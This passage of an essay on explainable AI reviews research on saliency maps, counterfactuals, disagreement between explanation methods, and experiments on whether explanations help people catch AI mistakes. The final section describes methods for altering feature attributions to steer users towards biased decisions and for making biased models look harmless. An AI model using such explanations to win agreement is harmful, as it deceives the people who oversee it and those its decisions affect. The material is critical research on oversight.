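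Gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers developed variants that give clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its pictures are often sharp and convincing, and show the object's outline.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until no learned weights remained. In the other, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it could memorise but which had no real connection to the images. A map that describes what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

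When the weights were random, gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same. Shuffling the labels altered guided backpropagation's maps somewhat, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. For integrated gradients, a similarity score that took account of positive and negative values fell to zero almost at once, yet a person could still make out the bird in the map after many layers had been randomised. An analyst could easily have mistaken a useless network's map for a genuine explanation.

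Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A doctor who sees the outline of a tumour highlighted may think that the network had a sound basis for detecting the tumour, but an edge detector, which has no information about tumours, would highlight the same outline.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, which fits the original results. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more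 useful than it seemed in 2018, when most of the images had a single obvious subject.

Researchers routinely run the same checks on newer systems. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its attribution method is sensitive to a model's weights, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for an image classifier designed to show how each patch contributes. These are improvements on methods that ignored the model, but the checks are easy to pass. A program that used the model's weights to generate arbitrary pixel colours would also pass.

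Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that even an accurate saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Both maps show which part of the picture the network used, but not why it favoured one label.

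### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. An example is "you would have received the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". A program finds such a statement by searching for an altered file x′ that is as close as possible to the real file x but leads to a different decision:

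minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Anyone with access to the model can check the statement by running x′ through it. Unlike Shapley values, the statement also answers the question about the pay rise.

But many such statements are true of the same decision. Even with the simple scorecard, the bank could choose from three, involving missed payments, debts or years in the job. Which is "closest" depends on how the program compares, say, £1,000 of income with a year of employment, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

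*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines a public dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features each. Under a common type of black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Of the explanations that worked for a typical applicant under one model, fewer than half still worked under a second model that reached the same decision. An applicant who makes the changes a bank's explanation recommends may therefore find that they no longer suffice after the bank updates its model.

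In the tiny credit model, "a higher income would have reduced your risk to 0.1" and "another postcode would have reduced your risk to 0.1" are both true. An officer who sees only the statement about income learns something accurate about the model but has no reason to suspect that the postcode mattered just as much.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often different methods give different reasons for the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusal and another showed it as a factor against refusal.

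The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. They used data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Their measures included feature agreement, the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only the shared features in the same position. If one explanation lists income, debts and missed payments in that order, and another lists debts, income and home address, their feature agreement is two-thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

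For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more about loan applicants than about defendants, possibly because the loan files had 20 features and the defendants' files had seven. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

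In a further study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them resolved these disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to do so, and two used another measure, such as a test of faithfulness.

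These samples are small, but choosing explanations by intuition is worrying because it selects for plausibility. In the home address case, an analyst who expected missed payments to matter would discard the explanation that named the address, which was the only sign that something was wrong.

The methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The two rankings in the credit example differed because they answered different questions. LIME's contributions and SHAP's shares also measure different things, and nearly all the interviewed data scientists knew that the raw numbers were not comparable. But the loan officer usually sees one list, headed "reasons", with nothing to show which question it answers.

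One response is to make the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains a model for both accuracy and agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This might make models easier to summarise. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong, and the paper takes no position on how much such explanations are worth.

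*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are closely correlated, as income and postcode often are, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Several models may predict equally well, although one relies more on income and another more on postcode. If the bank retrains its model every month, it may sometimes get one kind and sometimes the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then keep changing, while a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about some of them. The only other option is not to rank the two features against each other, which leaves the ranking incomplete. The core proof is four lines long and has been verified by proof-checking software.

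The paper recommends an ensemble method, which draws on many models instead of one. This may suit a bank that wants to know which features generally predict default. It is less helpful to an applicant whom one model rejected, because an average over many models may not describe the one that rejected them.

### Must a post hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin thinks that choosing a different explanation method wouldn't solve the problem. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Rudin concludes that users can't trust such an explanation or the black box, and she recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

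Rudin also argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that includes race can imitate one that uses only those two factors. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

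Ribeiro and his colleagues had accepted much of this before she wrote. They agreed that an explanation can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and aimed only for faithfulness near one case. They thought a partial account could still be useful, and ran an experiment that supports this. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to recognise snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

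The explanations only highlighted patches of the photographs and did not describe the network's calculation, but they were enough to reveal the classifier's fault. However, the researchers had planted that single, obvious fault. Faults in a lending model with hundreds of correlated inputs may not show up so clearly.

Rudin's 90 per cent argument goes too far as a general rule, because people reasonably use many sources that are sometimes wrong. Which explanations are unfaithful matters more than how many are. In the example of a thousand loan files, 100 recommendations were wrong. If a tenth of the explanations are unfaithful and these are spread evenly, 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations still come with a faithful explanation. If the unfaithful explanations all fall on the wrong recommendations, none do, although the explanations still match the model in 90 per cent of cases. The second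 possibility is plausible because an unusual file can cause errors in both the model and a simple approximation of it.

Her argument is also stronger against an approximation meant to reproduce the whole model than against a counterfactual, which describes only the effect of a particular change. "Another postcode would have reduced your risk to 0.1" is true even though it leaves out the role of income. Its value to the officer depends on who chose it from the available true statements, and why.

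### Who chooses the explanation?

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, and it is useful for them to compare several methods. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to contest the decision, while the bank wants to avoid a dispute. The bank can choose from many defensible explanations the one that is hardest to challenge.

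The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings and, in many cases, the reference population. In a simulation with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another just by changing the population, as in the credit example. The bank can also choose between models. On a set of medical data, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. None of these choices involves a false statement. A cruder danger, which researchers have demonstrated, is that a provider can make a biased model produce harmless-looking explanations.

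Regulators could remove some of this freedom by fixing the method, the settings and the population in advance. Bordt and colleagues agree that some methods are clearly unreasonable and some settings have sensible defaults. But they doubt an examiner could object to one accurate model merely because another would have produced different explanations. They also argue that the examiner has no correct explanation to compare the bank's with, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output.

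That last claim is probably too strong. The tiny credit model has a definite reason for its output, and an explanation can still be false even when several others are true. If a model never uses missed payments or anything correlated with them, an explanation that cites them is wrong. Bordt and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that very different explanations can often be faithful to the same model. Their evidence comes from simulations on small public datasets, so it shows how much freedom a bank would have to choose between explanations, but not how often banks use that freedom.

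They mostly discuss the bank and the applicant. They treat a company that builds a skin cancer system and the doctors who use it as cooperative, because both want correct diagnoses. The loan officer's position depends on the vendor. A vendor that wants correct lending decisions would look for the explanation that best helps officers catch mistakes. A vendor paid for each recommendation that officers accept wants more acceptances, and can choose the reference population that puts income ahead of the postcode.

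They advise an outside examiner to ignore the explanations and test the model. The examiner needs to be able to run cases through the model even to check that an explanation relates to it at all. With that access, she can change the postcode on a thousand files, leave everything else alone, and see how many recommendations change. The loan officer could do the same for a single file if the vendor's software let her edit and rerun it.

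## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

Even an explanation that describes the real grounds for a recommendation may not protect the loan officer, because she may not notice that the grounds are bad. Premise 3 assumes that she will. Researchers test this by giving people advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, with or without explanations, and recording how often they follow the advice. Explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice in some experiments but helped them catch mistakes in others, mainly when the explanations made the advice quick to check.

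### More right decisions, fewer mistakes caught

Suppose a lending system gives a loan officer the right recommendation on 800 of 1,000 files. She can only approve or decline, so whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, she makes the right decision. Without explanations, she accepts 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

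| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts | 640 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong recommendations she rejects | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Right decisions in total | 740 | 780 |

With explanations, the officer's share of right decisions rises from 74 to 78 per cent, but the share of the system's mistakes that she catches falls from 50 to 30 per cent. A bank that measured only accuracy would miss this fall and conclude that the explanations had worked. The explanations have made her more likely to accept any recommendation, which raises accuracy only because most recommendations are right. She would make even more right decisions, 800, if she accepted every recommendation without reading it.

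More generally, let *p* be the system's accuracy. If explanations raise acceptance of right advice by *r* and acceptance of wrong advice by *w*, the share of right decisions changes by:

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

In the example, the officer's accuracy rises by 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. When the system is right 80 per cent of the time, a 10-point rise in how often she follows right advice outweighs any rise of less than 40 points in how often she follows wrong advice. If the system were right only half the time, the same changes would reduce her accuracy from 65 to 60 per cent.

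The gap between the two acceptance rates is a better measure of how well she tells right advice from wrong. In the example, it shrinks from 30 points to 20. An experiment that tests premise 3 therefore has to report acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

### Judging the fat on a plate

Overall accuracy is especially misleading when an AI system is much better at a task than people are, because anything that makes people defer to it will improve their results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe how some researchers avoided this by choosing tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. Bansal and colleagues did so in 2021, using tasks such as judging a text's sentiment and answering law school admission test questions. Explanations, even ones written by people,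 seemed to make participants more likely to accept the AI system's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the answers.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of explanation. They showed 102 online participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. Some participants had no help, some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, and some saw a recommendation with an explanation. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time.

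One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. When the system was wrong, the explanation could reveal why. For example, when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four "similar" photographs showed the wrong dish.

Participants without help answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those given a bare recommendation and 74 per cent for those who also saw explanations. Even with explanations, participants scored slightly lower than the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting every recommendation. Separating the results for right and wrong recommendations shows a large difference between the two kinds of explanation.

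| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Overall, with the AI right 75% of the time | 74% | 73% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Participants' overall accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of explanation, but they caught far more mistakes with the photographs. Because this compares the two explanations only with each other, it doesn't establish whether either helped people catch more mistakes than a bare recommendation would.

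This experiment is still one of the most direct tests of premise 3, because the explanations could show the mistake behind a recommendation. Anyone can tell a churro from a sweet potato fry, but participants accepted 37 per cent of the wrong recommendations with the photographs and 52 per cent with the lists. They were online workers with nothing at stake, and a professional might look more carefully. However, the explanations a loan officer sees will rarely contain a mistake as obvious as the wrong dish.

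### Why trust ratings are a poor guide

The ingredient lists helped participants less when the system was wrong, but when asked to choose, 65 per cent said they trusted the system with the lists more, 68 per cent found it more helpful and 63 per cent preferred it. A vendor who chose the design users preferred would have picked the one that was worse for catching mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a proxy task, a simpler exercise that stands in for a real decision. They told 183 other participants how much fat was on each plate and asked them to predict the AI system's decision, a common way for researchers to test whether people understand a model. Participants predicted equally well with either kind of explanation, getting 64 per cent right. Most of them trusted and preferred the photographs, whereas most of the people who made actual decisions preferred the lists.

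Buçinca and colleagues think the two groups differed because the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people deciding about the meal could ignore them and accept the recommendation. They suspect that participants found the lists demanding, accepted the recommendations to save effort, and may even have taken the difficulty as a sign of the AI's competence.

In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while they made the actual decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention than they otherwise would have. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but a bank that tests its explanations by interviewing officers could make the same mistake, because the officers would read far more carefully in the interview than they do at their desks.

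The wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues showed that explanations could lead students to distrust a faulty classifier. However, the students' whole task was to evaluate the classifier. A loan officer has to decide about an applicant, and she can do that without ever asking whether the system is reliable.

### Can people catch mistakes about car prices?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied predictions that participants could not check. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw the AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of which features had influenced the answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the system, normally 98 per cent accurate, was right only half the time.

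Participants made a "positive consultation" when they gave up a wrong judgement for a right recommendation, and a "negative consultation" when they gave up a right judgement for a wrong recommendation. Over the 12 cars, they averaged 0.60 positive consultations and almost exactly one negative consultation, so the advice did them more harm than good.

The effect of the explanations is harder to establish. Participants who saw them rated the system as somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more negative changes. But in the statistical model, among people with the same level of trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the system more transparent made fewer negative changes.

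The model's coefficients show how the two effects combine:

- direct effect of transparency on negative changes: −0.255
- indirect effect through trust: +0.211
- indirect effect through responsibility: +0.217
- total: +0.173

A positive total means that people who found the system more transparent made more harmful changes overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can act as a persuasive cue. But in the same model, the explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192. Multiplying this by 0.173 gives a very small effect of about 0.03.

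The simplest comparison is also weak. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making negative changes was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 participants. Participants also answered the questions about trust and responsibility after finishing the task, so trust may have led them to follow the system, or they may have rated it highly because they had already followed it.

This experiment gives little evidence that explanations caused people to accept more mistakes. It gives better evidence that feeling informed makes people more willing to follow advice in general. In the model by Matschak and colleagues, people who found the system more transparent made more changes, both helpful (a total effect of +0.174) and harmful (+0.173).

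### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, found a clearer effect with written reasons. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should advance to the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

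Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale, than when they worked alone. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and others, though "expert" meant anyone affiliated with MIT Solve, including its financial sponsors.

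Lane and colleagues stress that these rationales do not reveal how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The same text-generation process produces both, and the rationale is a plausible story that fits the recommendation. The experiment therefore measured the influence of a plausible explanation, whether or not it was faithful. A loan officer who asks a chatbot to justify its advice likewise gets a plausible explanation that may not reflect how the chatbot produced the advice.

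Following a recommendation more often is not necessarily a mistake, because the recommendation may be right. A later version of the research addressed this by comparing decisions with a benchmark. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that four human experts supplied the benchmark, and Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) gives the same total of 228 evaluators. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, evaluators were more inclined to accept an incorrect AI decision when the model explained itself and did better when it gave no reason.

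This is direct evidence against premise 3, from people doing work they might really do. Its main weakness is that "incorrect" meant disagreeing with four experts. That standard is reasonable for a factual criterion, but other experts might have disagreed with these four on matters of judgement, where written reasons had the most influence.

The researchers also recorded mouse movements. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Engaging with the reasons may have helped them find mistakes. Or they may have doubted the recommendation from the start and clicked more because they were looking for evidence to justify rejecting it.

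### Scans and air strikes

Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which participants used AI advice to make medical diagnoses, and explanations again both helped and hurt. When the AI diagnosis was right, written explanations from a language model improved participants' accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the diagnosis alone or examples of similar images did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with the written explanations, compared with 14.6 per cent when they saw only the diagnosis. The explanations often made participants more confident whether or not the AI was right.

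As in the loan example, whether such explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the system is right. Either way, patients with a wrong AI diagnosis are worse off, and their doctors may be less likely to seek a second opinion if an explanation has made them more confident.

Some professionals instead rely too little on AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI prediction and their own information as independent, although both may rest on the same features of a scan. Information about the context of the case did help. Unless radiologists can correct these errors, the researchers recommend giving most cases to either a human or the AI, and rarely to both. Their experiment was not about explanations, but if professionals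 ignore good advice, an explanation that makes them accept more of it could improve their decisions even if it doesn't help them spot bad advice.

Military officers may also be reluctant to follow AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

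*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. When they received more detailed information, the difference disappeared. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky presents this as a challenge to legal scholars, who often assume, without experimental evidence, that humans will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

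The result is important because it comes from military personnel, and because the researchers looked for overreliance and didn't find it. However, they compared AI advice with human advice, and people can rely too much on both. If officers approved 70 per cent of the unjustified strikes recommended by a human analyst and 60 per cent of those recommended by an AI system, they would show algorithmic aversion but still approve most of the AI system's mistakes.

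The experiment measured whether participants approved a strike, which doesn't show whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An explanation that removes a commander's reluctance is useful if the target is correct, but if the system has picked out a civilian's house, that reluctance may be the last protection the people inside have. So the experiment shows that explanations can change how military personnel respond to AI advice, but it doesn't show whether premise 3 is true for them.

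The setting also matters. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions, which is very different from processing targets under pressure during a war. The Australian Army Research Centre used realistic simulations in which participants had to make moral decisions about lethal force, and concluded that people may not always take an AI system's information into account. In those cases, the quality of the explanation would make no difference.

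### When is an explanation worth checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of getting it right, often without being aware of it. On this view, overreliance is a choice, and a better explanation can change it by making the answer easier to check. They disagree that people are too lazy or biased to use explanations well, as the results so far might suggest.

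A simplified version of their account shows how this works. Suppose that a right answer is worth £1 to someone, and that the AI system is right with probability *p*. If she accepts its answer unchecked, she gains *p* pounds on average. If she checks, and checking always reveals the right answer, she gains £1 minus the cost of her effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if:

cost of checking < (1 − *p*) × £1

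Suppose a right answer is worth £1 to a user and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Checking its answer is then worth up to 20p of effort. If checking takes 60p of effort without an explanation, she won't do it. An explanation that reduces this to 40p makes no difference, but one that reduces it to 10p does. If the task is so easy that checking takes only 5p of effort, she will check with or without an explanation.

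In this version, a more accurate AI makes people less careful. When the AI is 95 per cent accurate, checking is worth only 5p, so she would ignore even the 10p explanation. This fits the earlier finding that recruiters put in less effort when they had a more accurate AI system.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When it was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

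In the first study, highlighting had no detectable effect on overreliance in small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25) mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large (50 by 50) ones. An unplanned analysis suggested that it also improved accuracy in the large mazes. The results for small and large mazes matched the account's predictions, but the researchers had expected highlighting to help in medium mazes too.

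The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The directions contained the same information, but participants had to trace them through the maze. They accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted path. An additional analysis found no difference between the directions and no explanation.

In the third study, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made the AI's mistakes almost impossible to miss. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people don't follow advice they can see is wrong.

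The other two studies examined what people stood to gain. In one, overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the other, participants could solve a maze for 100 credits with only the AI system's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

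These experiments are good evidence that explanations can help people notice mistakes. They also show that making an explanation easier to use can matter more than providing the same information in another form. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld make the stricter argument that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's answer.

A maze is a nearly ideal case for that argument. An unbroken path from the start to an exit proves the answer is right, and a path through a wall proves something is wrong. Most explanations prove much less. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were "perfect" and that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show whether a prediction is correct. They also caution that a low-stakes puzzle, which some participants enjoyed, may not represent decisions in medicine or law.

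### Does the cost of checking explain the mixed results?

Much of the evidence fits their account. The table compares what people could check with how they treated wrong advice.

| Task and explanation | What the explanation made easy to check | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | Whether the path crossed a wall | Lower than without an explanation |
| Large maze, written directions | Very little without tracing the path | About the same as without one |
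| Meals, similar photographs | Whether the system had recognised the dish | Lower than with a list of ingredients |
| Car prices, SHAP | Which features influenced the answer, but not the true price | No clear difference |
| Competition entries, written rationale | Little on matters of judgement | Higher than without a rationale |

Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the account to explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that judging the sentiment of a text may have been so easy that explanations saved no effort, and that the explanations for the law school questions were too complicated to help. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known. Unless researchers measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, they can attribute almost any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard.

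The account also doesn't explain why, in the experiments on diagnoses and competition entries, people accepted more wrong advice with explanations than they did without them. It implies that people will ignore an explanation that takes too much effort to check and behave as if they had seen only the recommendation, as they did with the written directions in the mazes. People in the diagnosis and competition experiments didn't check the explanations either, but they may have treated a fluent rationale as a sign of competence or found its argument convincing.

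The effort needed to check the AI's answer therefore explains fairly well when explanations help, but it doesn't explain why they sometimes do harm. Trust and a shift in responsibility might explain the harm, although the evidence for them from the car prices is weak. If people respond to how persuasive the text is instead of checking it, a vendor could make an explanation better at winning agreement without making it any more useful.

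An explanation helps the loan officer most when it points to a particular fact. A link to the relevant bank statement, for example, would let her find the mistyped debt figure in a minute. Without the link, she might have to search the whole file, and with forty files to clear she probably wouldn't. Providing the link requires no new theory of how the system works.

But after confirming the figure, she still doesn't know whether the applicant will default, and no explanation can make that prediction easy to check. Even if the explanation is faithful, it is hard to spot when the system has weighted a legitimate factor badly, because each fact in the explanation can be correct and relevant while the recommendation is wrong.

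Her incentives also differ from those of the maze solvers, who earned 50 cents for each right answer in the high-bonus condition. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home or a business, but the officer will probably never hear about it. If the bank rewards her for clearing files quickly, checking works against her own interests and mostly benefits someone else. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that she may sign without checking even when the explanation is good, and that the bank could change this by giving her more time or rewarding her for finding mistakes.

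## Can an explanation itself be used to manipulate?

A loan officer's decision depends on the explanation as well as the recommendation, so someone who can't change the recommendation may still be able to change her decision by altering the explanation. Premise 4 rules this out by assuming that no person or training process has shaped the explanation to win agreement. When researchers deliberately broke that assumption in experiments, altered explanations changed people's decisions even when the recommendations stayed the same, and people mostly rated the altered explanations as highly as genuine ones. An accuracy test would not reveal such a change because it measures only the accuracy of the recommendations.

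### Changing only the explanation

According to Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed in 2020 that editing explanations by hand, for instance to hide sensitive features, could mislead people about whether to trust an AI model. In the home address case, that would mean deleting the address from the list of reasons.

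Li and Yin's 2024 study tested whether a program could alter explanations automatically, without access to the AI model. Their method resembles the one Dezfouli and colleagues used in the squares game, where a program learned to predict people's choices and then used those predictions to steer them.

They first recruited 272 people online to make decisions with an AI recommendation and a feature attribution. Each person worked on one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. The AI models were right between 62 and 86 per cent of the time. For each task, they then trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. These networks were correct 65 to 79 per cent of the time.

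Next, the researchers picked the decision they wanted people to make in each case, and a program searched for attribution scores that the network predicted would lead people to make it. The total score still had to support the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation would not openly contradict it. This is a weak restriction. Suppose the genuine explanation for "decline" gives the home address 5 points against the applicant, missed payments 2 points against and income 1 point in favour. Any other set of scores that counts against the applicant overall would also pass, including one that gives the address zero points.

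In the harmful version, the desired decision depended on a person's group. The program tried to make people predict that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would, or that every man earned more than $50,000 and no woman did. For the texts, the desired decision depended on the text's political leaning or on the race of the people it attacked. New participants saw the same AI recommendations with either altered explanations or genuine ones from SHAP or LIME.

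Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. If participants wrongly predict reoffending for 40 per cent of the Black defendants who stay out of trouble but only 25 per cent of the white ones, the difference in false positive rates is 15 percentage points. The false negative rate is the share of defendants who reoffend after participants predicted they wouldn't, out of all those who reoffend. For both rates, a difference of zero is fair.

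| Task | Fairness with harmful explanations | Accuracy with beneficial explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Larger gap in false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending | Larger gap in false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Biased text | Larger gap in false negatives (p < 0.01) | Significantly higher |
| Toxic text | Weak evidence of a larger gap in false positives (p < 0.1) | No clear difference |

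Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the altered explanations had no effect. The harmful explanations made decisions less fair on every task, but on each task the effect appeared in only one of the two error rates. The evidence is weak for toxic text.

Participants also rated how useful and understandable the explanations were, and how well they revealed the AI's decision-making. The altered explanations scored about as well as the genuine ones, except that people judging toxic text trusted the AI more with LIME. Li and Yin infer from these ratings that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. Participants weren't asked whether anything seemed odd, but the inference is plausible because few people know what a genuine SHAP explanation should look like.

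An automatic check might not have done much better. The total of the harmful scores correlated with the AI's predictions about as closely as LIME's did (0.38 to 0.73, compared with 0.40 to 0.78). A bank that rejected explanations for poor agreement with the model would have rejected many of LIME's too.

### Steering people towards better decisions

Li and Yin also used the method to help people. They combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. The combined answer was generally more accurate than either, so the program altered the explanations to steer people towards it. Accuracy improved on three of the four tasks. In the fourth, which involved toxic text, participants already got more than 80 per cent right with ordinary explanations, so they had less room to improve.

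These explanations were no more faithful than the harmful ones, because the program again chose the scores for their effect on people. A loan officer who received them might make more correct decisions, but she would be wrong about why the system made its recommendations. If a rejected applicant asked her for the reasons, she could repeat ones that the program had invented to influence her.

*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) reviews Fukuchi and Yamada's own attempts to deliberately influence users' decisions through explanations. Their system predicts how much seeing an explanation, or having it emphasised, will influence a user, then biases the explanations to guide the user towards a better decision without coercion.

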